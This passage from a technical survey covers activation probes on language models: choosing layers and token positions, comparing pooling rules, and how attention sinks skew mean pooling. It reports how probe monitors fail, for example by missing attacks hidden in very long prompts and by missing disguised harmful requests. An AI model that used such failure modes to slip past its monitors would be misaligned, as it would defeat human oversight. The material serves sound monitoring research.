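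Jin and colleagues have not checked causally that the model reads the answer at these layers, and an experiment by He and colleagues gives a reason to do so. In Qwen3-8B-Base, attention to the name around layer 24 contributed little, whereas the jump found with RIFT is at layer 25 in the 4B model, which has the same number of layers. The results do not contradict each other, because the models and prompts differ. Still, a layer found with RIFT is only a candidate until a probe or an ablation confirms it.

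### J-Lens loudness: finding tokens to probe

Dimofte and colleagues propose a way to find promising tokens without labels. Their method uses the Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. To build the lens for layer ℓ, they measure how small changes to activations at that layer affect the final layer, then average the results over many texts to get a matrix. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's output step gives a probability p(v) for every token v in the vocabulary.

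The loudness of a property at layer ℓ and position t is the logarithm of the total probability of a list V of related words:

loudness(ℓ, t) = log Σ p(v), summed over the words v in V

For the model's next move in a maze, the list of words for GPT-OSS-20B had 446 entries, including "left" and its equivalents in other languages. If the lens gives "left" a probability of 0.2, "up" 0.1 and the other words on the list almost nothing, the probabilities add up to about 0.3, and the loudness is log 0.3, or about −1.2.

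The researchers chose the layer with the highest average loudness, which was 15 in GPT-OSS-20B and 27 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Within each piece of written reasoning, they then took the 20 loudest tokens at that layer (60 for Qwen, which reasons at greater length). For comparison they selected tokens at random and with the logit lens, an older method that applies the output step directly to the activation. Their main table tests every probe on every selection of tokens. These are the balanced accuracies of the linear probes, with chance at 0.25:

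| Tokens used for training | GPT-OSS, J-Lens tokens | GPT-OSS, logit-lens tokens | GPT-OSS, random tokens | Qwen, J-Lens tokens | Qwen, logit-lens tokens | Qwen, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-Lens | 0.800 | 0.689 | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.430 | 0.320 |
| Logit lens | 0.759 | 0.726 | 0.620 | 0.476 | 0.450 | 0.342 |
| Random | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.655 | 0.432 | 0.421 | 0.347 |

Every probe did best on the J-Lens tokens. In GPT-OSS, even probes trained on random tokens scored 0.751 on J-Lens tokens, compared with 0.655 on random ones. The advantage must therefore come largely from the tokens being read, not from better training data. But on random tokens, probes trained on J-Lens tokens did worse than probes trained on random ones (0.609 against 0.655 in GPT-OSS), so a monitor that has to read every token should be trained on a broad sample.

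The researchers then trained probes on the same tokens at other layers. The loud tokens beat the random ones at every layer tested. In GPT-OSS, accuracy on the loud tokens stayed between 0.795 and 0.818 from layer 11 to layer 20, and their lowest accuracy at any layer, 0.693, was still above the random tokens' highest, 0.668. Depth mattered more in Qwen, where accuracy on the loud tokens rose from 0.347 at layer 5 to 0.506 at layer 27. This increase is about as large as the gap between loud and random tokens at layer 27, so the choice of layer matters about as much as the choice of tokens in Qwen.

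The sweep doesn't show whether the best tokens change with depth, because Dimofte and colleagues ranked the tokens once, at the loudest layer, and used the same ones at every layer. Testing this would require ranking the tokens again at each layer.

The labels are another weakness because a probe may partly read the model's upcoming answer. Each token's label was the move the model chose when the researchers cut off its reasoning there and made it answer. They therefore ran a second test with a label taken from the maze, which was whether the goal lay to the left or right. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 0.884 on loud tokens and 0.792 on random ones. This reduces the concern, but the goal's side still correlates with the next move.

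The gain over a simple rule was also small. With one token per sentence, linear probes trained and tested on the loudest token reached 0.606, and those trained and tested on the closing punctuation mark reached 0.580. A second property, the contents of a given maze cell, could not test the method because linear probes barely beat chance on it whichever tokens they read. The evidence for loudness is therefore limited to one kind of information in one environment. It supports using the score to suggest which positions to compare, but not as a substitute for comparing them.

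### Accuracy after the reply begins

Once the model starts its reply, information about the prompt may become harder to read at the new positions. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, mainly studied whether rounding differences between computing set-ups affect probes, but the experiments also measured accuracy as the reply grew. Three models read sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes collection of film reviews and continued the text for 20 tokens. Khatri trained separate probes at each position to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For logistic regression, the accuracies, averaged over four layers, were:

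| Model | Last prompt token | Generated token 5 | Generated token 10 | Generated token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 77.4% |

By token 20, accuracy had fallen by 8 to 12 points. Each position had its own probes, so poor transfer between positions cannot explain the drop. More likely, the later activations mainly serve to continue the new text, for which the original sentence's sentiment matters less, but the study did not test this.

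Averaging over layers hides differences between them. At the last prompt token, the layers at 50%, 75% and 100% of depth reached about 90%, while layer 3, an early layer, reached 75.1%. On a second task, spam detection, linear probes lost 6 to 7 points by token 20, but small neural networks with one hidden layer lost only about 2 to 3. Much of the information was still there, but linear probes could use it less well. On the film reviews, the networks did no better than the linear probes.

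Properties of the reply can behave differently. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens of the reply remained. They compared a fresh reading at every generated token with a single estimate made at the end of the prompt and reduced by one for each token written. The fresh readings were better by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the average error was 36.6 tokens with fresh readings and 44.0 with the countdown. Falling accuracy is therefore a reason to read at the prompt when probing for a property of the prompt, but it is weak evidence about where to read for a property of the reply.

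### When a late layer contains the answer

In the toy example, a probe at token 10 and layer 28 reads the letter the model is about to write, which is usually also the letter at token 3. But if the letter at token 3 is M and the model is about to write K by mistake, this probe will probably output K, while a probe at token 3 and layer 15 will still output M. The two probes look equally good on prompts that the model answers correctly.

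In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos. They trained probes to detect whether the video shown so far contained the evidence needed for the answer, with labels based on when that evidence appears. At the last prompt token, the probes scored best between 50% and 80% of the way through the layers in all seven models they compared.

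Before editing activations to test their influence, the researchers measured how well a probe could read the letter of the model's own multiple-choice answer at each layer. In late layers, the probe's AUROC was 0.996–0.997 across four groups of videos and five models. They ruled out layers where the letter was easy to read, because an edit there could change the answer directly without affecting anything that leads to it. Every layer where the evidence probe scored above about 0.72 also had an AUROC of at least 0.90 for the answer letter, so they had to intervene at a middle layer, where the property they cared about was harder to read.

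They applied the rule only to interventions. Using it to rule out probing late layers would be too strict, because a readable answer doesn't prove that a probe relies on it. Testing the probe on examples where the model's answer doesn't predict the property can show whether it does. When Ben-Ami and colleagues split one dataset by whether the model had answered correctly, their evidence probe had an AUROC of 0.753 on right answers and 0.722 on wrong ones, so it was not just detecting correct answers. A comparison of probe sites can still report how readable the model's answer is at each layer. If the probe is meant to predict the answer itself, a late layer is a good place to read.

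### Searching layers and positions together

Neither a layer sweep at one position nor a position sweep at one layer can be trusted, so layer and position have to be searched together. The full grid for the toy example would have 280 probes (28 layers times 10 tokens), and each extra probe raises the best score that could arise by chance. It is usually enough to test two to five positions, chosen for the reasons given earlier, at about four depths each.

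In published sweeps, the best layer is usually near the middle of the model. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked before the output layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, and between one third and two thirds of the way through the model in 35 of them. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports an average best depth of 60% across Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models. But an average can hide the copying step, so the grid should include layers on both sides of it. One third, one half, two thirds and five sixths of the depth are reasonable choices, or roughly layers 9, 14, 19 and 23 in a 28-layer model.

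With three positions, this makes 12 probes. In the toy example, the probe at token 3 would succeed at all four layers and the probe at token 10 only at layer 23, which would show that the letter moved between layers 19 and 23. When a score jumps like this, it makes sense to probe the layers in between, at that position only. Where neighbouring layers score about the same, as in the middle of GPT-OSS-20B, a finer search gains little. RIFT and loudness can help select candidate layers and positions for the grid beforehand, from unlabelled text.

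A probe that reads every layer at every token avoids the choice of position but needs more labelled data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared such a probe with one that reads only the last token at one layer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the larger probe had 100,352 weights and the smaller had 3,584. In judging whether statements were true, the smaller probe needed fewer labels to come close to its best score in all five model families. A small grid of simple probes is therefore the better starting point when labels are scarce, although the larger probe overtook the smaller one on Qwen2.5 once there were many labels.

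## Choosing the pooling rule

The pooling rule matters most when texts vary in length. Kramár and colleagues trained two probes on the same short prompts, with nearly the same design apart from the pooling rule. On very long prompts, one probe missed 88% of attacks and the other missed 3%.

### Eight rules and their assumptions

The probe's score at token t is s(t) = w·h(t) + b, and n is the number of tokens. The notation omits the layer. Sums and maxima run over the whole text unless the table gives a different range.

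| Rule | Score for the text | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s(n) | The model has gathered the evidence at the end of the text |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s(t) | Most of the text carries evidence |
| Maximum | max s(t) | One token is enough, and no harmless token scores as high |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average of s(t) over any k adjacent tokens | The evidence fills a run of about k tokens |
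| Exponential moving average (EMA) | max e(t), where e(t) = α s(t) + (1 − α) e(t−1) and e(0) = 0 | The evidence comes in a short run of uncertain length |
| Softmax | Σ a(t) s(t), where a(t) = exp(s(t)/φ) / Σ exp(s(j)/φ) | Tokens with high scores deserve more weight |
| Attention probe | Σ a(t) v·h(t), where a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σ exp(q·h(j)) | The probe can learn which tokens matter, and its weights still work on new texts |
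| MultiMax | Σ over heads i of max vᵢ·y(t) | There are several clues, each at its own token |

The EMA blends each token's score with the blend from the previous token. With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues use, a token contributes half of its score at its own position, a quarter one token later and an eighth after that, so the blend depends mostly on the last few tokens. The text's score is the highest value the blend reaches.

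Softmax pooling lies between the mean and the maximum. If the temperature φ is very large, all tokens get about the same weight and the result is close to the mean. As φ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the highest-scoring token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 5.

Under softmax pooling, a single direction w sets both a token's score and its weight. An attention probe learns two directions from labelled examples, a query q that sets the weight and a value direction v that sets the score, so it can give a large weight to a token that is evidence of harmlessness. These weights are separate from the attention inside the language model. Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and v, and add up the results.

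The research group EleutherAI also gives each head a position bias p, so that the weight depends on q·h(t) + p·t. When q and p are both zero, every token has the same weight and the probe computes a mean. As p grows, the weight concentrates on the last token. An attention probe can therefore reproduce the two simplest rules, mean pooling and reading the last token, but training does not always find the better one.

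Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax for long inputs. A small neural network turns each activation h(t) into a shorter vector y(t), each head finds its highest value anywhere in the text, and the probe adds up these maxima. They also combined attention with rolling windows. In this design, each head takes an attention-weighted mean within every run of ten tokens,

r(t) = Σ a(j) v(j) / Σ a(j), summed over the ten tokens ending at t

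and keeps the highest r(t) in the text. Here v(j) is the head's value at token j. Tokens outside a window cannot take weight from those inside it.

### Scoring first or pooling first

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the result is the same as scoring every token and then averaging:

w·[(1/n) Σ h(t)] + b = (1/n) Σ [w·h(t) + b]

If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), a probe with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 gives each token a score of 3, so the average score is 3. The average activation is (1.5, 1.5), which also scores 3.

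With the maximum, the result depends on whether you pool the token scores or the activations. The highest token score is 3, but taking the larger value of each coordinate gives (3, 3), an activation that no token had, which scores 6.

Researchers nevertheless use the name "max pooling" for both procedures. McKenzie and colleagues take the maximum over token scores, while Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, take the maximum of each activation coordinate across tokens. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also reduce the activations to one vector before applying their linear probes. A paper that reports results for max pooling should specify whether it pools before or after scoring. Taking the maximum over token scores is useful for a monitor because it identifies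 the token that triggered the alarm.

Even with mean pooling, the result depends on whether averaging comes before or after any nonlinear step. Token scores of 4 and −2 have a mean of 1, which logistic regression converts to a probability of 0.73. Converting each score to a probability first and averaging those gives 0.55. The order also matters if the probe is a small neural network.

The equality also holds only for a fixed w. Training on averaged activations minimizes the probe's error over texts, while training on single tokens minimizes its error over tokens, and the two usually produce different weights.

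### A ten-token passage in a short and a long text

Suppose that a probe scores each token in a ten-token passage at +4 and every other token in the text at −2. Without the passage, the mean score would be −2. With it, the mean is −0.8 if the text has 50 tokens and −1.994 if it has 10,000. The passage therefore raises the mean by 1.2 in the short text but by only 0.006 in the long one, where ordinary variation between texts would hide it.

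The table compares the rules on these two texts and on a harmless text of 10,000 tokens in which a single stray token scores +4. The rolling mean has a window of ten tokens, the EMA has α = 0.5 and the softmax has φ = 5. In the attention probe, a token that scores +4 has e³ (about 20) times the weight of one that doesn't.

| Rule | Passage in 50 tokens | Passage in 10,000 tokens | Stray token in 10,000 tokens |
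|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | −0.80 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Maximum, or MultiMax with one head | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4 | 4 | −1.4 |
| EMA | 3.99 | 3.99 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0.72 | −1.98 | −2.00 |
| Attention probe | 3.00 | −1.88 | −1.99 |

With a threshold of 0, only the rolling mean classifies all three texts correctly. The example favours it because the window is as long as the passage. With a window of 40 tokens, the length McKenzie and colleagues used, the best window would contain 10 tokens at +4 and 30 at −2, and the score would drop to −0.5. The example also puts the last-token rule at a disadvantage, because in a real model the last token's activation can depend on the passage, so a last-token probe may detect the passage.

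The attention probe fails on the long text because its weights must add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the passage. The passage's share of the weight is

10e³ / (10e³ + n − 10)

which is 83% in the short text and 2% in the long one. To keep half of the weight on the passage, its tokens would need a lead in q·h(t) of ln((n − 10)/10) over the others. This comes to 1.4 for 50 tokens, 6.9 for 10,000 and 11.5 for a million. A probe trained only on short texts has little reason to learn such a large lead.

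The maximum avoids dilution, but every harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate per token is p and the tokens are independent, the rate per text is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, the false alarm rate per text is 0.5% for a text of 50 tokens and about 63% for one of 10,000. To keep the rate for the longer text at 1%, p would have to be about one in a million. Scores at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so false alarms probably cluster in a few passages. This would make the rate per text lower than these figures, but it would still rise with length.

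Averaging over a window protects against isolated errors, as the last column of the table shows. The EMA protects less because half of the stray token's score enters the average immediately. A smaller α would give earlier tokens more weight and make the EMA less sensitive to single tokens.

### Attacks in long prompts to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested several of these rules in probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read a layer halfway through the model and were trained on short prompts and conversations. The long test prompts contained a request within a very large amount of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

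For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They used the same data to set the threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The validation data contained no long prompts either, so both the probe and its threshold had to generalize from shorter prompts to long ones.

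| Rule in training | Rule in scoring | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Mean (linear probe) | EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
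| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
| Rolling attention | MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 8.12% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | Attention | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |

Mean pooling and the ordinary attention probe both performed acceptably on short attacks but missed most of the long ones, as expected from dilution. The paper's text describes a different problem with the attention probe, too many false alarms on long inputs, but its results table shows no false alarms.

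The training set-up may also have hurt the linear probe's results. Kramár and colleagues had tuned it for larger probes, and their linear probes did clearly worse than standard logistic regression on public datasets. This could explain some of the errors on short attacks, but it could hardly explain a rise in missed attacks from 14% to 99%.

Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the attention probe, so its formula can work at this length. Presumably the probe learned to score the tokens that matter further above the rest. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Rolling attention did nearly as well when trained only on short texts.

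The researchers selected the rolling attention probe in the sixth row for their further experiments. When they resampled their 100 training runs, it had a lower overall test error than the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples. It beat the version with MultiMax scoring in only 48%, so the results don't show which of the two is better.

Rolling windows did not help when text length stayed similar between training and test. On public datasets with Gemma-2-9B, where training and test texts came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling version 0.979.

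### Training with one rule and scoring with another

Scoring a probe with a different rule from the one used in training can produce many false alarms, as in the fourth row of the Gemini results. The researchers trained that probe with attention and then scored texts by each head's maximum. It caught every long attack but raised a false alarm on 43.97% of the long harmless prompts.

A likely reason is that attention training does little to lower high values at tokens with almost no weight, because those values barely affect the training error. The maximum ignores the weights, so it picks out these values. Training with MultiMax penalises high values at any token in a harmless text, and false alarms fell to 7.76%.

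Using the same pooling rule for training and scoring does not always prevent false alarms. A 20-head probe trained and scored with MultiMax raised them on 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. Mismatched rules can also work well. The rolling attention probe performed well with MultiMax scoring, perhaps because its training already keeps the highest window score low on harmless text.

Part of the problem is the threshold. Kramár and colleagues repeated the analysis with missed attacks counting a fifth as much, which favours stricter thresholds. False alarms from the attention probe with MultiMax scoring fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, while missed short attacks rose from 8.35% to 24.13%. The new weighting could also change which of the 100 training runs they kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference. Dilution remained a problem, with the linear mean probe now missing all the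 long attacks and the attention probe missing 92%. A stricter threshold can therefore reduce false alarms from a rule that takes a maximum, but it also misses more attacks. A probe that dilutes the signal needs a different rule or longer training texts.

A more extreme mismatch is to train a probe on last tokens and then take its maximum over the whole prompt. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, did this with three chat models. The training data were plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, and the probes read the last prompt token. The tests used new harmful requests, the same requests in disguised form, and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the share of prompts flagged by the last-token probe and by an alternative, the trajectory model:

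| Model | Plain harmful, last token | Disguised harmful, last token | Harmless, last token | Disguised harmful, trajectory model | Harmless, trajectory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The last-token probes missed between 13% and 36% of the disguised requests. Making the probes larger changed little for Llama and Mistral and made detection worse for OLMo3. When Doda took the maximum over all prompt tokens, the probes flagged every disguised request but also every harmless test prompt. In Llama, the harmless prompts' scores averaged 0.229 at the last token, while their maximum scores over all tokens averaged 0.998.

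Doda argues that the evidence of harm was visible earlier in the prompt and had faded by the last token. In all 279 missed prompts where the original request could be located, the probe fired somewhere within it. But the probe also fires somewhere in every harmless prompt, so this is weak evidence. It would be stronger if the probe rarely fired on passages of similar length in harmless prompts. The last-token truth probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied to every token had the same problem.

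The trajectory model is better evidence that earlier tokens carry useful information. Doda reduced the activations at every token to 64 dimensions and fitted one statistical model to sequences from harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, divided by the number of tokens:

score = (1/n) [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)]

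This model was trained on all the token positions it later read, and its threshold was also set using the plainly worded training prompts. It flagged nearly all the disguised requests, with fewer false alarms than the last-token probe. It could be responding partly to the unusual form of the disguised prompts. Testing it on harmless requests in the same disguise would show how much the form affects its output.

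### When the evidence runs through the whole text

For some properties, most of the text matters, so max pooling discards useful evidence. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues, tool use and statements about mental health.

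Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. Max and rolling-mean pooling nearly matched the best rules on one set of medical dialogues but were less consistent elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from every token. They suggest that a few specific words may have been enough in those dialogues.

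These probes had a good AUROC but were not sufficient as monitors on their own. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best prompted or fine-tuned language model.

Their examples also show how an attention probe can go wrong in a short text. In one prompt, the word "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave most of its weight to the innocuous words "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. In another, putting a harmful request after a request for a holiday itinerary reduced the score. Attention and softmax probes also needed a minimum number of training examples to reach their best results, and the mean probe was strongest when there were few examples.

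EleutherAI compared mean, last-token and attention probes on the activations of two small Gemma models. Mean probes generally did better than last-token probes on one group of datasets, which included news topics, product reviews and banking queries, but last-token probes generally did better on another group, Neurons In A Haystack. So neither pooling rule is a safe default for every property.

Attention probes with eight heads beat mean probes on most datasets in the first group, while those with one head had mixed results. On the second group, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe. Training may not find the better solution, even when the more flexible rule can represent it. Mean probes improved when EleutherAI trained them with a different optimisation algorithm, and the eight-head probes won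 every time only against the weaker mean probes. A fair comparison of pooling rules therefore needs well-trained versions of the simple ones.

An attention probe's weights can show what it has learned. On a dataset of short biographies, EleutherAI's probe attended to words related to gender. If the aim is to detect a person's occupation, the probe may be relying on gender because the two are correlated.

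For text that the model writes itself, Wang and colleagues found a clear advantage for the mean. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene and took the final-layer activations of the first 128 tokens it generated. A good vector for a caption should be close to those of captions whose images look alike. The researchers therefore compared the similarities between the caption vectors with the similarities that a vision model found between the images. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated data score about 0:

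| Vector for the generated text | Agreement with the images |
|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.411 |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 0.351 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.293 |
| Best single token | 0.291 |

Even the best single token, chosen after the results were known, did much worse than the mean. Mixing vectors from the beginning, middle and end of the reply also did better than using vectors from any one part, which suggests that the parts carry complementary information. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the caption-image pairs, so averaging alone does not raise the measure.

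Averaging over the prompt's tokens brought no such gain. The mean scored 0.184, about the same as single tokens near the end of the prompt. Because of the causal mask, including early prompt tokens can dilute the information in later ones. McKenzie and colleagues also read text the model had been given, but got poor results from the last token. They trained classifiers for one property, whereas Wang and colleagues measured general similarity in meaning without training a classifier, so the two results may not conflict. Wang and colleagues' result is a reason to try the mean on replies, but it does not establish that the mean is the best rule for detecting a specific property such as deception.

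The pooling rule can also affect how far to trust the score as a probability. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a world event would turn out right. They compared the mean, attention and covariance pooling, which records how activation coordinates vary together across tokens:

C = (1/n) Σ (Lᵀh(t)) (Rᵀh(t))ᵀ

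The learned matrices L and R reduce each activation to a few numbers, and a linear probe takes the entries of C as input. In an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, attention and covariance probes distinguished correct from incorrect forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident.

AUROC does not measure overconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The effect also varied between models. In GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe had a calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates) of 0.102, close to the best value for any probe, 0.097. Overconfidence matters little if the threshold is chosen on validation data, but it is a problem if a developer treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of success.

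### From the expected signal to a pooling rule

The expected distribution of the signal across tokens narrows the choice to one or two rules, and testing on validation data can settle which to use. The validation data should include harmless texts as long as the longest ones the monitor will process, because dilution and the build-up of false alarms don't show up in short texts. The probe should use the same rule in training and scoring unless there is a specific reason not to.

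| Expected signal | Rule to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model gathers the evidence at one known token | That token alone, often the last | The signal may be weaker there in unusual prompts |
| Most of the text carries evidence, such as its tone or the stakes of a conversation | Mean; softmax or attention if there are enough labels | Long irrelevant text dilutes the signal, and attention sinks can distort the mean |
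| The whole reply carries complementary evidence | Mean over the reply tokens | A brief lapse in a long reply disappears |
| A few informative tokens, in texts about as long as the training texts | Attention probe with several heads | Longer texts dilute the weights, and the scores may be overconfident |
| A short passage in a text of any length | Maximum of rolling means, or rolling attention, with a window about as long as the passage | A window of the wrong length weakens the signal |
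| A short run of uncertain length | EMA, with a smaller α for longer runs | With a large α, single stray tokens can raise an alarm |
| One decisive token | Maximum over token scores | False alarms increase with length |
| Several separate clues | MultiMax | False alarms increase with length, and more heads can make them worse |

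## How attention sinks distort a probe

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, but one token can dominate the mean if its activation is much larger than the others. In most decoder-only models, the first token has such an activation in the middle layers, with a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These massive activations mostly occur at attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention though they carry little content. The mean over a whole prompt therefore includes a large vector that has nothing to do with the text, and its contribution depends on the text's length.

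### How the first token becomes a sink

An attention head gives every token it can attend to a raw score z, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights:

a(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σ exp(z(k))

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head responds to city names, and the text has 500 tokens but no city. If every raw score is 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2%, and the head adds an average of 500 irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. If there is one more token with a raw score of 10, that token gets 98% of the weight, and the head adds little more than the vector it takes from that token. If this vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

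Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token comes to play this role in Llama and Qwen models. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. In these models, the early transformations turn its activation towards a particular direction s. An early MLP then amplifies whatever lies along that direction. For a handful of coordinates, the MLP's output is roughly

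output(k) ≈ λ(k) (s·x)²

where x is the normalised input and λ(k) is very large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become massive together and in almost fixed proportions. This happens at layer 2 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and at layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found a sudden jump at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B.

Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in a text. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations, depending on the model. The same items rarely did so later in a text.

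Once the large values are in the residual stream, they stay there, because the middle layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Before each attention step, the model normalises the activation by dividing the vector by its length and multiplying it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For example, two sink tokens with the four-coordinate activations (1000, 500, 3, −2) and (1000, 500, −4, 1) become (1.789, 0.894, 0.005, −0.004) and (1.789, 0.894, −0.007, 0.002), which are almost identical. Later heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from the sink in every prompt, and many learn to give it a high raw score whatever the text is about.

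Near the end of the model, one or a few layers cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 31 does this.

The first token's norm, meaning the length of its activation vector, shows the same rise and plateau in other models. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports these values, with layers counted from 0:

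| Layer | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 593.7 | 265.0 |
| 11 | 593.3 | 265.1 |
| 20 | 594.6 | 268.8 |
| Last (27 in Llama, 31 in Mistral) | 248.0 | 325.8 |

In the middle layers of both models, the first token's norm is about 14 times that of a typical token. It falls in the last layers of Llama but not in those of Mistral, so the sink does not always disappear by the end. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that late layers reduce the difference mostly by making the other tokens' activations larger.

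They divide a model's depth into three phases. Attention is spread widely across tokens in at most the first 20% of layers, sinks dominate until about 85% of depth, and attention then becomes sharp and local. Their linear classifiers did best between 25% and 75% of depth. The layers that are usually best for probing are therefore also where the first token's activations are most extreme.

### Why models develop sinks

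The simplest explanation, as in the city example, is that softmax forces every head to attend to something, and a sink lets a head do nothing. If this is right, sinks should disappear when the attention weights no longer have to add up to 1. Sigmoid attention without normalisation removes that constraint, and language models with up to a billion parameters develop no sinks when they use it.

A related explanation is that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' activations could become too similar to be useful. Heads that attend to a sink stop contributing to this averaging. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention was spread widely in early layers and became much more concentrated once massive activations appeared. This timing fits the explanation but doesn't show that sinks develop for this reason.

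Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also connect sinks to a collapse of the representation, in which a single direction accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activations. They prove that a massive activation forces such a collapse. If M is the squared norm of the first token and R is the sum of the squared norms of all the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total. If the first token has a norm of 1,000 and each of 49 others has a norm of 20, this bound is 98%. The result describes all the tokens together, so it doesn't mean that the other 49 activations carry less information. The collapse may not affect a probe that leaves out the first token.

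To test causation, they removed the MLP's contribution to the BOS token at the first layer of LLaMA3 8B. This eliminated both the collapse and the sinks. The share of heads that gave BOS an average of at least 30% of their attention fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M, similar interventions prevented the collapse but left the sinks in place. Massive activations therefore seem necessary for sinks in some models but not in others.

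Two further studies suggest other causes. Ruscio and colleagues (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, argue that sinks emerge early in training because they give the model a stable coordinate system. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace the sink in GPT-2-style models to a combination of a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the keys. Models that lack any one of these components still develop sinks. Different models evidently develop the same attention pattern in different ways, so a finding about one model's sink may not hold for another's.

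### How the mean reveals the length of a text

Let c be the first token's activation, which is the same in every prompt, and m the average activation of the other n − 1 tokens. The mean over the whole text is

(1/n) Σ h(t) = m + (c − m)/n

When c is much larger than m, this is approximately m + c/n. The second term depends only on the number of tokens. Suppose the sink has a norm of 1,000 and every other token has a norm of 20:

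| Contribution to the mean | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The sink | 20 | 2 |
| All other tokens, if they point in the same direction | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| All other tokens, if they are perpendicular to one another | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Real activations lie between the last two rows, because they share some common component but also partly cancel. The sink contributes at least as much as all the other tokens combined in the 50-token text, and its contribution is ten times smaller in the 500-token text.

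A linear probe on the mean has the score

score ≈ w·m + (w·c)/n + b

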